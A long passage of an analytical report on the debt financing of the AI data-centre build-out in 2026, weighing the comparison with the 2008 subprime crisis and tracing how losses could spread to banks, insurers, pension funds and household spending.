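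The total debt is probably higher than $680 billion. According to EconoTimes, that figure includes public bonds and private securities that large institutions can trade among themselves, but leaves out some debt that companies place directly with a few investors. Private credit funds also make loans that the Fed cannot easily count.

Treating the $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees as debt would exaggerate the burden. The Fed warns that these figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with the debt on the companies' balance sheets. A 15-year lease at $1 billion a year adds $15 billion to the Fed's total, but if it begins in two years and the interest rate is 6%, the payments are worth only about $8.6 billion today. The company also gets the use of a building, which it may be able to sublet.

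Guarantees inflate the total further, because Barr's figure is the maximum that companies might have to pay. Meta might owe nothing in Louisiana if it stays or if the campus keeps its value. But a collapse in demand for AI would leave companies with unwanted leases and make them pay on guarantees at the same time, so it would also be a mistake to assume that most of the $3 trillion will never matter.

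The Bank of England has estimated the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes reports that this includes both debt and contractual commitments, which helps explain why it is higher than the Fed's $3 trillion.

### Who holds the safer and riskier debt

Hyperscaler bonds suit investors who want steady payments, such as pension funds, insurers and bond funds. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt funds hold the riskier slices of data centre debt. A business development company is an American investment fund that lends mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. Ordinary savers can buy shares in many of these funds.

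EconoTimes reports that some of the same groups also hold shares in the vehicles that borrow. In the earlier example, a fund that owned both the shares and the junior debt of a data centre would lose its entire investment, while an insurer with only senior debt would lose nothing. The risk to insurers that hold AI debt therefore depends largely on which tranche they hold.

Banks are often exposed indirectly, because they lend to the funds and developers as well as to the technology companies. The largest American bank groups have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to this network of borrowers, which includes utilities. Barr warned that a fall in prices can become worse when investors cannot tell who holds the risk.

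By autumn 2026, holders of riskier loans were already showing signs of caution. The prices of business development companies had fallen, some funds were limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than coming in, according to 樊. These funds lend to many industries, so AI may not be the cause. The extra interest that investors demanded on high-yield bonds had risen only slightly, and it had barely changed on investment-grade bonds.

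### Oracle as a warning sign

Investors have been much more worried about Oracle. It sells established business software, but it has borrowed heavily to build data centres for AI developers, especially OpenAI. 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of Oracle's future revenue at about half. Oracle's lenders therefore depend partly on OpenAI, which has never made a profit.

In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, one notch above junk, as its spending on AI data centres used up cash, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*. S&P said it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would need to spend in advance. Another agency, Moody's, rated Oracle one notch higher that month, at Baa2, with a negative outlook. (Baa2 is Moody's equivalent of BBB, so the two agencies did not quite agree.)

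Investors have become more worried about Oracle's debt, as the rising price of credit default swaps (CDS) shows. A CDS is the kind of default insurance that AIG sold before 2008. The yearly price of a five-year CDS on Oracle's debt reached 203 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on 20 July, the highest since records began in 2008, and 384.87 on 4 December, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. At the December price, protecting $10 million of the debt costs about $385,000 a year.

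A rough formula turns this price into a chance of default. If s is the yearly price and R is the share of their money that lenders recover after a default, the yearly chance is about

p = s / (1 − R)

If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed, as is usually assumed, a price of 3.85% a year for Oracle's credit default swaps implies about a 6.4% chance of default each year. Over five years the chance is about 27%, compared with about 16% at the July price. These figures overstate the chance of default that investors expect, because sellers of protection charge extra for bearing the risk. Some buyers may also use Oracle's swaps to protect themselves against trouble in the whole AI industry. But the rise between July and December is hard to dismiss. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December and the yield on its 2031 bonds reached 8.47%, after the report that OpenAI had missed its quarterly revenue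 goal by nearly 20%.

A cut in Oracle's rating to junk would have effects beyond the company, because funds that can hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell its debt. In July, Bloomberg's index of investment-grade bonds held about $117 billion of Oracle's debt, more than that of any other company outside finance, according to 赵, in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. One more cut by S&P would not necessarily remove Oracle from the index, because Bloomberg uses the middle rating when three agencies rate a company. Morgan Stanley analyst Lindsay Tyler said in July that a fall to junk was not imminent but depended in the longer term on whether Oracle could complete its projects and earn money from them.

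One of those projects ran into trouble in September. Prior's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning* (2026) reports that Oracle had agreed to lease Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico for OpenAI. Oracle sent the developer, a company owned by Blue Owl, a "force majeure" notice. In such a notice, a company claims that events outside its control prevent it from meeting its obligations on time. According to an unnamed source in BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), Oracle cited possible delays in securing electricity, although the contract made Oracle responsible for the power.

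The same source said Oracle could not end the lease under any circumstances and had to keep paying the cost of the project's debt, although the notice sounded like an attempt to get out. Oracle wanted to postpone the higher rent that begins when the campus is complete. Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project, on which it earns 9% a year during construction and expects about 11% afterwards. If that difference accounts for the whole increase in rent, a year's delay would save Oracle about $60 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

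The project's lenders should therefore be safe from a delay alone, as long as Oracle can pay. They face a larger risk if OpenAI cannot pay Oracle, because Oracle would still owe rent on a campus it could not easily fill. Oracle said Project Jupiter remained on schedule, and Blue Owl said the notice did not change the financial commitments.

### The weaker position of the neoclouds

Neoclouds face the same risks with less income from other businesses. CoreWeave had little room for error even during the boom. In the third quarter of 2025, its revenue was more than double that of a year earlier, but it made a loss because its net interest costs of about $311 million far exceeded its operating profit of about $52 million. It also lowered its 2025 revenue forecast because an outside developer was late in delivering a data centre. A neocloud can have signed customers and still run short of cash,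 because customers start paying only when the computing power is available.

Higher interest rates make neoclouds' debts harder to repay. A neocloud with $20 billion of debt pays another $400 million a year if its average rate rises by two percentage points. The Bank of England has warned that weaker AI borrowers face higher costs when they refinance, according to EconoTimes. Shareholders have also reacted sharply to bad news. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on 4 December, more than Oracle's. When a neocloud's share price falls, it has to sell more new shares to raise the same amount for repaying its lenders.

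## How far does the mortgage comparison hold?

The mortgage comparison is better at explaining how lenders can misjudge AI debt than how the losses would spread. Many AI loans look separate but depend on the same few customers, just as thousands of mortgages depended on national house prices. But most investors in AI debt have borrowed less than investment banks had in 2008, and few of their lenders can demand repayment overnight.

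### Who makes the comparison, and what they claim

The technology writer Ed Zitron has made the best-known version of the argument. In July 2026, in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, he compared data centre SPVs with CDOs, and the data centres with subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with a high risk of default. An SPV can repay its debt only if a customer pays for the computing power, and Zitron expects that many of these customers will never appear. Because most deals are worth at least $500 million, he thinks 10 or 15 defaults could start a panic.

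The comparison with CDOs is weak. A mortgage CDO bought low-ranked slices of many mortgage pools. An SPV that owns one campus and borrows against it does not repackage other debt in this way, and is closer to a company with a mortgage on its factory. Zitron himself accepts that the danger this time does not come from derivatives.

Zitron also overstates the surplus of data centres when he says developers plan 15 times as much capacity as customers want. He starts with the 190 gigawatts of planned data centres that the research firm Sightline Climate counted in February. Cooling and other overheads would leave about 140 gigawatts of that for computing. At $12 billion a gigawatt, customers would have to pay $1.68 trillion a year, or 14 times the $120 billion he thinks they spend now. But many planned data centres are never built. In the same count, only about 15 gigawatts were under construction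 for completion by 2028. By Zitron's method, customers would have to pay about $130 billion a year for that capacity, so demand would have to roughly double. He doubts the construction figures, and developers have announced more projects since February.

Notes on the Crises' *No Ed Zitron, AI bond issuance is not AI's "Subprime Mortgage Crisis"* (2026) rejects the comparison even if developers abandon many data centres. Zitron planned to reply that smaller companies could spend far more than his critic assumed. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on how much of the debt is owed by companies that are not already rich.

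Other writers see the likeness in hidden debt. *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026), by six researchers at the European Central Bank (ECB), warns about commitments that work like debt but do not appear on balance sheets. It also lists suppliers that finance their own customers, credit ratings that bond investors may doubt, loans that outlast the assets they paid for, and growing leverage outside the banks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, compares these risks with events before 2008. In *The US Economy Is Becoming Highly Dependent on a New and Untested AI Industry*, an interview with Polychroniou (2025), the economist Gerald Epstein draws a similar parallel and adds that some of the financing vehicles rely on short-term borrowing.

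Naked Capitalism's *Yet More AI Bubble Worries, Now on Debt Side* (2025) compares lenders' eagerness with the worst phase of subprime lending. TechRadar's *'Subprime data center crisis' could threaten the global economy*, which draws on Zitron, instead stresses the belief that demand will keep growing. Most bubbles involve that belief, including the telecoms one, so it gives little reason to expect a banking crisis in particular.

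An anonymous column used the mortgage comparison to estimate when an AI bubble might burst. It likened the rent that AI companies must start paying as data centres open in 2027 and 2028 to the low "teaser" rates on subprime mortgages, many of which jumped between 2006 and 2008. Baker (2026), in *The Timing of the AI Bubble Burst and the Subprime Collapse*, found this persuasive until he remembered that lenders had also made hundreds of billions of dollars of such loans in 2004 and 2005, so the same method would have predicted trouble in 2005 or 2006. While house prices were rising, borrowers could refinance or sell before the higher rate ruined them. AI developers can likewise pay rent on new data centres for as long as their revenue grows fast enough or investors keep funding them, and it is hard to predict from the opening dates when those conditions will end.

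### AI debt beside the mortgages of 2007

AI debt is much smaller than mortgage debt was. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, counts about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of project and data centre finance, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities, and $35 billion of loans to specialist computing companies, secured by chips and other assets. The total is about $1.07 trillion.

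The next table compares his figures with those for 2007. It assumes that American GDP was $14.5 trillion in 2007 and is about $32 trillion in 2026. The figures for subprime mortgages and CDOs come from the Open Markets Institute.

| Type of debt or commitment | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| All American home mortgages, 2007 | About $11 trillion | 76% |
| Subprime mortgages, 2007 | $1.3 trillion | 9% |
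| CDOs, 2007 | $2 trillion | 14% |
| AI debt, 2026 | $1.07 trillion | 3% |
| AI debt other than hyperscaler bonds, 2026 | $545 billion | 2% |
| Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees counted by the Fed, 2026 | More than $3 trillion | 9% |

The rows for 2007 overlap because many CDOs held claims on subprime mortgages. Hepp's total is probably too low. His figure for private credit is an estimate, and the Fed counted more than $1.1 trillion of public AI debt alone. But even twice his total would be a smaller share of the economy than subprime mortgages were.

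AI looks as large as subprime only if the comparison includes the Fed's full $3 trillion figure for commitments. Most of that sum is the seven companies' own future rent and purchases. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts guarantees for other companies at only about 4% of it, or $120 billion.

The ECB has also compared subprime mortgages with the whole American private credit industry, which lends to many businesses besides AI. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara, each totals about $1.5 trillion, but subprime mortgages equalled 10.9% of GDP in 2006 and private credit equals about half that share today.

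A smaller market can still produce large losses. Zitron estimates that data centre debt totals $500 billion to $750 billion, and that lenders would lose at least 80% of it if most of the buildings stood empty. That would be a loss of at least $400 billion to $600 billion. Hepp's stress test gives a loss of $60 billion to $140 billion, partly because it assumes that many tenants keep paying.

### The comparison, feature by feature

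| Feature | Mortgages before the crisis | AI debt in 2026 | Which looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' income | Many subprime borrowers could pay only by refinancing | Hyperscalers have large profits; some AI developers and neoclouds depend on new funding | Mortgages |
| Collateral | Houses, which last for decades | Long-lasting buildings, and chips that age within a few years | AI debt |
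| Correlation of defaults | High when house prices fell everywhere, but lenders assumed it was low | High if demand for AI disappoints | Similar |
| Final customers | Millions of households | A few AI developers and hyperscalers buy much of the computing power | AI debt |
| Tranching and ratings | CDOs turned low-rated tranches into triple-A ones, sometimes repeatedly | Usually one layer of tranches, with ratings based on a strong tenant or guarantor | Mortgages |
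| Opacity | Off-balance-sheet vehicles and complex securities | Off-balance-sheet leases and private loans | Similar |
| Household debt | Near a record relative to GDP | Below its historical median relative to GDP | Mortgages |
| Short-term funding | Investment banks borrowed overnight | Mostly long-term bonds and loans | Mortgages |
| Leverage of the holders | Bear Stearns had about $33 of assets for each dollar of capital | Low at private credit funds, high at hedge funds and large life insurers | Mortgages |

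The features do not matter equally. As in earlier booms, the last two do most to decide whether losses turn into a banking crisis.

### Where AI debt looks safer

Rich companies owe about half of Hepp's total. Meta or Alphabet can repay bonds from advertising revenue even if AI disappoints, whereas a subprime borrower usually had only a wage and a house. But this advantage is shrinking. The five big hyperscalers spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend roughly twice that in 2026, so their investment may soon exceed the cash their businesses generate. They sold about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, $120 billion in 2025, and more than $120 billion in the first half of 2026.

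Households have borrowed little to take part in the boom. According to 樊, the Fed found in its November report that most American homeowners had substantial home equity. A family that defaulted in 2008 could lose its home, and many other families cut spending to keep up with their mortgages. If an SPV defaults, its lenders take over a data centre. People would still lose savings and jobs in an AI crash, but it would not leave millions of them owing more than their homes were worth.

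Investors in AI debt are also less exposed to runs. Epstein's description of vehicles that rely on short-term borrowing fits the 2000s better than the largest AI deals. The bonds behind Meta's Louisiana campus, for example, mature in 2049. The ECB found that private credit funds have little debt and mostly long-term funding, according to Ara. Unlike a bank, such a fund can often limit withdrawals without failing.

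Borrowers can still get into trouble when their loans mature. Project loans are shorter than hyperscaler bonds, and a developer may be unable to refinance. Hepp therefore expects losses to emerge gradually, through delayed projects, private restructurings and lower valuations. Gradual losses give everyone more time to respond, but also let funds delay admitting them.

The two cases differ most in how often investors bet on the same loans. Before 2008, banks created "synthetic" CDOs, which held credit default swaps on mortgage bonds instead of the bonds themselves, so investors could bet on bonds that somebody else owned. Zitron cites a study that found about 5,500 mortgage bonds in CDOs more than 36,000 times, or six to seven times each on average. Every dollar lost on one side of a swap was gained on the other, but this did not help a firm such as AIG that had taken the losing side too often.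 Some investors trade swaps on Oracle and other AI borrowers, but there is no sign of repeated betting on data centre loans on a similar scale.

Zitron argues that losses could still bring down lenders because neither banks nor private funds have to keep reserves. This is misleading about banks, which must hold capital to absorb losses. According to 樊, the Fed reported that banks' capital was close to a record high. The Fed was more worried about hedge funds, whose leverage was the highest since its data began in 2013, and about the largest life insurers.

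### Where AI debt looks riskier

AI chips are much worse collateral than houses. American house prices fell by about 27% between 2006 and 2012, but they usually recovered if a lender waited long enough. Chips lose value as faster ones arrive, and Hepp notes that nobody yet knows what a used one will be worth. But most AI lenders rely more on a company's profits or a tenant's rent for repayment than on chips. The $35 billion of specialist loans that Hepp counts is only about 3% of his total, though a single chip deal for Anthropic in June 2026 was just as large.

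The small number of customers is a bigger problem. Zitron estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use at least 70% of the computing capacity of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Apart from those two and the hyperscalers, he found hardly any customers that spend more than $50 million a year with smaller providers. The companies do not publish enough to confirm his figures, but OpenAI's share of Oracle's contracts clearly shows that demand depends on a few customers.

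Suppose a fund makes 20 equal data centre loans, each with a 10% chance of default. If the loans depend on 20 unrelated tenants, the chance that at least half of them default is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 10 to k = 20

which is about 1 in 140,000. If ten of the loans depend on one tenant and ten on another, half of them default whenever either tenant fails. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The fund expects two defaults on average in both cases, so the average gives no warning of the difference.

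Mortgage investors made the same kind of mistake, but theirs was harder to spot. They had to work out that thousands of separate borrowers all depended on house prices, whereas a lender to an AI data centre can ask who the tenant is. But the risk is easier to miss across a whole portfolio. Hepp describes an institution that owns hyperscaler shares, a data centre fund, a private credit fund and a stake in an insurer, and treats them as four different investments. All four could depend on the same contract with one AI developer.

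A default is easier to resolve when few parties are involved. One lender and one tenant can renegotiate a lease in private. In the mortgage crisis, millions of homeowners needed new terms, and investors in different tranches often had conflicting interests.

Guarantees concentrate the risk further. In the June deal, Apollo and Blackstone created an SPV to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which makes the chips, promised to cover any shortfall if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt. Because of that promise, the senior lenders charged only about as much as they would charge Broadcom itself. But Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips, so it would be weakest when it had to pay. Hepp compares Broadcom with the bond insurers that guaranteed mortgage securities before 2008.

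AIG was hurt most by having to hand over cash whenever the CDOs it insured fell in price. Some AI guarantees have no such requirement. Nvidia's largest, worth up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio, pays only if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so a fall in chip prices would not trigger it.

### Hidden commitments and doubtful ratings

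The ECB estimated that eight technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026. Lichtenberg compares these with Citigroup's investment vehicles, which sat outside the bank's accounts until it took back $49 billion of their assets in December 2007. The vehicles had bought long-term assets with short-term debt, and Citigroup was trying to prevent a fire sale. Most AI leases, by contrast, will reach the companies' balance sheets on a known timetable, as each building opens. The ECB expects the full debt to appear there "gradually" if earnings disappoint.

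Calling these commitments "hidden" also overstates their secrecy, because investors can count them from the companies' own filings, as central banks did. Finding out who would bear the losses on the private loans is much harder. Lenders were already dividing data centre debt and selling it to other investors in 2025 (Fortune, 2025), so the bank that made a loan may no longer hold the risk. Hepp could not reliably measure suppliers' loans and guarantees.

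Demand is harder to judge when suppliers finance their customers, but this problem is more typical of the telecoms boom than of the mortgage crisis. Some profits are also circular. The ECB notes that Alphabet and Amazon reported income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, which is also their customer.

Credit ratings are another partial match. The bonds for Meta's Louisiana campus had an A+ rating but paid more interest than Meta's ordinary bonds. By mid-2026, about 80% of the data centre securities sold since early 2025 were trading at wider spreads (the extra interest that investors demand over safer debt) than when they were issued, according to Bloomberg figures that Zitron cites. Zitron treats this as a sign of approaching trouble, and wider spreads do make new borrowing more expensive. But they also mean that investors are not relying on the ratings alone. Many buyers of triple-A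 mortgage securities relied on them, and the later downgrades surprised those buyers.

### Does the comparison strengthen the case for a rescue?

Opponents of a rescue take a political risk when they compare AI with the 2008 crisis. The government rescued financial firms that year mainly because officials feared that one failure would cause others. If AI companies could spread losses in the same way, the case for rescuing them would be stronger. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a related argument in late 2025, when he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "a reversal would risk recession".

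The Open Markets Institute accepts that AI is a bubble like housing but denies that it threatens the financial system in the same way. It concludes that technology companies can go through ordinary bankruptcy because they do not hold the money that households use to pay bills or billions of dollars of one another's liquid assets. An asset can be badly overpriced without being held by fragile banks, as telecoms shares were in 2000.

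But the institute also argues that opaque lenders and deceptive accounting hide the size of the risk. If so, nobody can be sure that the losses would stay with the technology companies and their investors. The institute's best answer is that the government could let an AI company fail and act only to stop the failure of its lenders from spreading, for example by quickly giving creditors control of an insolvent financial firm.

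Zitron's claims are harder to reconcile. In July he predicted that almost every financial institution would have to write off AI loans, and that a few bad deals could cause a "cataclysmic unwinding". Yet in *AI Isn't Too Big To Fail* he dismisses the idea that AI is too important to collapse. Both can be true only if the government can protect the financial system without rescuing AI companies. That is possible in principle, but help for lenders can itself be a bailout, as it was when public money for AIG reached the banks that had bought its swaps.

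Epstein accepts the parallel with 2008 but prefers a different response, in which public investment in housing, schools and health care would replace the lost spending on data centres. Researchers at Vanderbilt University want the government to prepare before a crash, and one of them, Asad Ramzanali, told The Capitol Forum that they had started by asking what harm a crash could do. A person can favour either approach and oppose a bailout without playing down the danger of contagion.

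Supporters of public help also need to explain why private lenders would need a government guarantee if customers will soon pay enough to cover the industry's debts.

### Which parts survive

AI investment resembles the 2000s mortgage boom in three ways: obligations sit outside the main accounts, loans would fail together, and guarantors would weaken in the same slump. These are good reasons to distrust reported debt and apparent diversification, but weak grounds for predicting another crisis like that of September 2008. AI has no close equivalent of the overnight funding, repeated repackaging of loans and household debt that made the mortgage losses so destructive.

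This conclusion depends on who holds the debt, which can change quickly. In its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the ECB judges that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, but warns that losses could reach them through links with other financial firms. If highly leveraged insurers or funds that rely on short-term loans bought more of the junior debt, the AI debt market would become more like the 2000s mortgage market, even if total borrowing stayed the same.

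## How could AI losses spread to banks, insurers, pensions and the wider economy?

Bank loans, insurers, private credit funds, pension and index funds, and a fall in spending could all spread AI losses to people who never chose to invest in the industry. The fall in spending would probably do the most damage. Large American banks could absorb heavy losses on their AI loans, but in a recession many of their other borrowers would default too. The danger from insurers and private credit funds is harder to judge because outsiders cannot see who holds the riskiest debt.

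### Bank loans

The Federal Reserve estimates that the largest American bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of AI exposure. The six biggest banks reported roughly $950 billion of common equity capital as of mid-2025, so the exposure is about as large as the capital that would absorb losses on it.

That comparison is less alarming than it looks, because exposure is the amount at stake rather than a forecast of losses. As EconoTimes explains, the total includes ordinary loans to large technology firms and to utilities, along with loans to data centre developers, SPVs and private credit vehicles. Microsoft could repay its banks even if AI disappointed, and a power company would still have its other customers. The expected loss on any group of loans is

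L = E × p × (1 − R)

where E is the amount lent, p is the share of loans that default and R is the share of the money that lenders recover. The total does not show how much the weaker borrowers owe, so the next table tries two assumptions. In the slump, 20% of loans to weaker borrowers and 2% of loans to stronger ones default, and lenders recover half. In the crash, the default rates are 50% and 10%, and lenders recover 40%.

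| Scenario | Loss if weaker borrowers owe $400 billion | Loss if weaker borrowers owe $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Slump | $46 billion (5% of capital) | $82 billion (9% of capital) |
| Crash | $156 billion (16% of capital) | $252 billion (27% of capital) |

Even the worst of these losses would leave the six banks with most of their capital. A bank could still get into trouble if it had lent much more than its rivals to weak AI borrowers.

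The Fed's yearly stress tests estimate whether large banks could survive a severe recession. In the 2025 test's hypothetical recession, unemployment rose to 10%, share prices halved and house prices fell by a third. The 22 banks tested lost about $550 billion, and their capital fell from 13.4% to 11.6% of their risk-weighted assets, still well above the 4.5% minimum. But the Fed did not design that scenario around AI, and the AI industry has borrowed heavily since.

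Banks also have a weakness unrelated to AI. According to 樊, the Fed found that they still have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which lose value when long-term interest rates rise. Silicon Valley Bank had such losses in 2023. A bank can recover its money by holding these assets until they mature, unless depositors leave first and it has to sell.

### Bank loans to private credit funds

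When a bank lends to a private credit fund, the fund's investors take losses before the bank does. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of data centre loans, paid for with $60 million from investors and $40 million from a bank. If the loans lose 30% of their value, the investors lose half their money. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than 60% of their value.

This protection is weaker if the bank has also lent to the data centre's developer and to the utility that supplies it. Banks also promise credit lines, which companies tend to use when other lenders pull back, so a bank's exposure can grow just as its borrowers become riskier.

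The 2025 bankruptcies of two companies in the American car industry, the lender Tricolor and the parts maker First Brands, showed how widely such losses can spread. Fed governor Lisa Cook said they had revealed unexpected losses at banks, hedge funds and specialist finance companies, according to Treasury Today's *Fed governors explore AI financial-stability risk* (2025). She was less worried about private credit itself than about complicated arrangements that had grown quickly and had never been through a full cycle of boom and bust, and much of the AI debt fits that description.

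### Life insurers

An insurer's shareholders absorb losses before its policyholders do. An insurer with $100 billion of investments that owes its policyholders $92 billion has $8 billion of capital. If it put $5 billion into junior data centre debt that became worthless, it would still have $3 billion of capital and could pay every policyholder. If it had instead bought $5 billion of senior debt that lost 10%, it would have lost only $500 million.

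The first insurer would survive, but it would probably have to raise capital or take less risk. It might stop lending to property companies and manufacturers that had nothing to do with AI. A downgrade can have a similar effect before any borrower defaults, because insurers have to hold more capital against junk bonds than against investment-grade ones. If Oracle's credit rating fell to junk, some insurers would want to sell its bonds at the same time as other investors.

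Runs on life insurers are slower and rarer than runs on banks because policyholders usually pay a charge to cash in an annuity early. But policyholders did rush to withdraw their money from Executive Life, a Californian insurer, after it lost heavily on its large holdings of junk bonds. State regulators seized the company in April 1991, and some annuity holders received less than it had promised them.

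The Fed's November report puts leverage at the largest life insurers near its historical high, so they have relatively little capital for each dollar of investments. The amount of AI debt they own is much less certain.

### Private credit funds that limit withdrawals

Many private credit funds open to individuals limit total withdrawals to about 5% of the fund per quarter. If investors in a $10 billion fund ask for $1.5 billion, the fund pays $500 million, and each of them gets a third of what they asked for.

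The limit on withdrawals means the fund doesn't have to sell loans in a hurry, and it makes a failure like that of Bear Stearns much less likely. But investors who need the money have to find it elsewhere, perhaps by selling shares or government bonds. Some may also ask for more than they need because they expect to receive only part of it, so the queue can grow even when the fund's loans are sound. Some funds were already limiting withdrawals in autumn 2026, so this could happen to savers without any large AI default.

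European regulators have the same worry about firms outside banking. The ECB found that some of these firms were more vulnerable and that protections against system-wide risks were less developed, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

### Pension and index funds

Pension savers are exposed to AI mainly through shares, often in index funds that invest heavily in a few technology companies. If three fifths of the $12.5 trillion in American workers' retirement accounts were in American shares, a 30% fall in the market would cost savers about $2.25 trillion.

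Who bears such a loss depends on the type of pension. A worker with an individual account gets a smaller pension or retires later. An employer that has promised a fixed pension must make up the shortfall, and for teachers or police officers that employer is a state or city.

Index funds are unlikely to fail, because they rarely borrow and owe investors only what the shares are worth that day. But they can spread a fall in AI shares to other companies, because when investors withdraw, the fund sells some of everything it owns, including shares in grocers and hospital companies. The ECB was concerned enough about large new listings and passive investing to include a special feature on them in its November review.

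Pension funds can do more damage if they use leverage. In September 2022, British pension funds had borrowed against government bonds or made similar bets with derivatives. When bond prices fell sharply, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further until the Bank of England stepped in as a buyer. American hedge funds could cause a similar spiral. Their leverage is reportedly at a record high and concentrated in a small number of funds, which trade government bonds and interest-rate derivatives as well as shares. A fund that lost money on AI shares might have to sell government bonds to meet its lenders' demands.

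European savers are exposed as well. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) describes the ECB's concern about "extreme market concentration" in American technology companies. Euro area investors also own bonds that these companies have issued in euros to pay for data centres, so if AI disappoints, they could lose money on both shares and bonds.

### Lower spending by households

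When share prices fall, households spend less even if they never sell. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) compared American counties whose residents owned different amounts of shares, and estimated that each dollar gained or lost in share wealth changes yearly spending by about 3.2 cents. The table applies that rate to an economy of $32 trillion.

| Fall in households' share wealth | Yearly fall in spending | Share of GDP |
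|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $160 billion | 0.5% |
| $10 trillion | $320 billion | 1.0% |
| $20 trillion | $640 billion | 2.0% |

The last row is close to an estimate by Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). She wrote in The Economist in October 2025 that a fall as severe as the dot-com crash would destroy more than $20 trillion of American household wealth and take about two percentage points off GDP growth. She estimated that foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion.

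Such estimates are uncertain because the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares. They may be able to keep spending through a brief fall in share prices, as most of them probably did during the correction of November 2026. A long fall would be harder to ignore, and people close to retirement might cut their spending sharply.

### An end to data centre construction

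A halt to construction would reduce GDP directly. AI investment in 2026 is between about 0.8% and 2.4% of American GDP, depending on the measure, so halving it would reduce GDP by 0.4% to 1.2%. The effect would probably be nearer the lower figure, partly because the United States imports much of the equipment. Chip factories in Taiwan, rather than American firms, would therefore lose some of the sales.

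Growth could slow even if nobody cancelled a project. If investment rises from $400 billion to $700 billion, it adds $300 billion to the economy's growth that year. If it then stays at $700 billion, it adds nothing to growth the next year.

If shares fell as much as they did in the dot-com crash and AI investment halved, GDP could be 2.4% to 3.2% lower than it would otherwise be. That is more than a normal year's growth, so a recession would be likely unless the government or the Fed responded strongly.

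The Fed responded to the dot-com crash with large cuts in interest rates, but it might be less able to do so in an AI crash. In 2026 rising energy prices pushed up inflation, and major central banks were raising rates, according to the ECB. Long-term government bond yields in advanced economies were at their highest in two decades. If inflation stayed high during an AI crash, rate cuts could raise it further.

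A recession caused by the AI crash would also lead to losses at banks, and could hurt even those that had never lent to a data centre. People who lost their jobs would miss payments on credit cards and car loans, and failing businesses would leave offices empty. Late payments on car loans were already far above their historical median in autumn 2026, although most households could still comfortably pay their debts.

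### What official bodies concluded in 2026

In its November report, the Fed called the banking system sound and resilient, but many people paid more attention to a survey published with it. In early autumn, the New York Fed questioned 23 people who worked for banks, securities dealers, funds or advisers, and 87% called AI a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The next most cited risk was a broad fall in risky assets, at 52%, according to Lichtenberg.

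The 87% represents 20 people, and their answers do not mean that they expected a crash. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (2026) shows that the spring survey asked which shocks would do the most harm "if realized", so it did not measure how likely those shocks were. "AI" also covered several worries. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks, complex financing and the possibility that weak AI earnings would pull down the whole stock market. The rise since spring is still striking, but it is weak evidence about any one of these dangers.

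Fed governor Michael Barr's speech in Milan on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, covered the AI industry's debts and how the use of AI could make a panic worse. Traders who rely on a few models trained on similar data might all sell at once. AI agents that manage people's money could also move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The run on Silicon Valley Bank was very fast even though customers still had to decide for themselves to withdraw their money.

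The ECB warned about banks' links with other financial firms and said AI shares could fall because of trouble financing the build-out or competition from cheaper AI models, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Cheaper models would benefit customers even if they caused AI shares to fall.

The IMF modelled a milder shock than Gopinath's. In January 2026 it estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter lending, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be a slowdown rather than a crisis, but the scenario did not include a fall as large as the dot-com crash.

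The Bank of England has warned about the refinancing costs of weaker AI borrowers. In December 2025 it also began studying how private markets would behave in a severe global recession, and it expects to publish its final results in early 2027. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, estimated that firms other than banks held 51% of the world's financial assets in 2024. The stress tests that suggest banks are safe therefore leave out much of the financial system.

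None of these bodies has published a full stress test of an AI crash that traces losses from AI developers through funds and insurers to banks. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that his staff had begun to model AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment.

### Bessent's case against systemic risk

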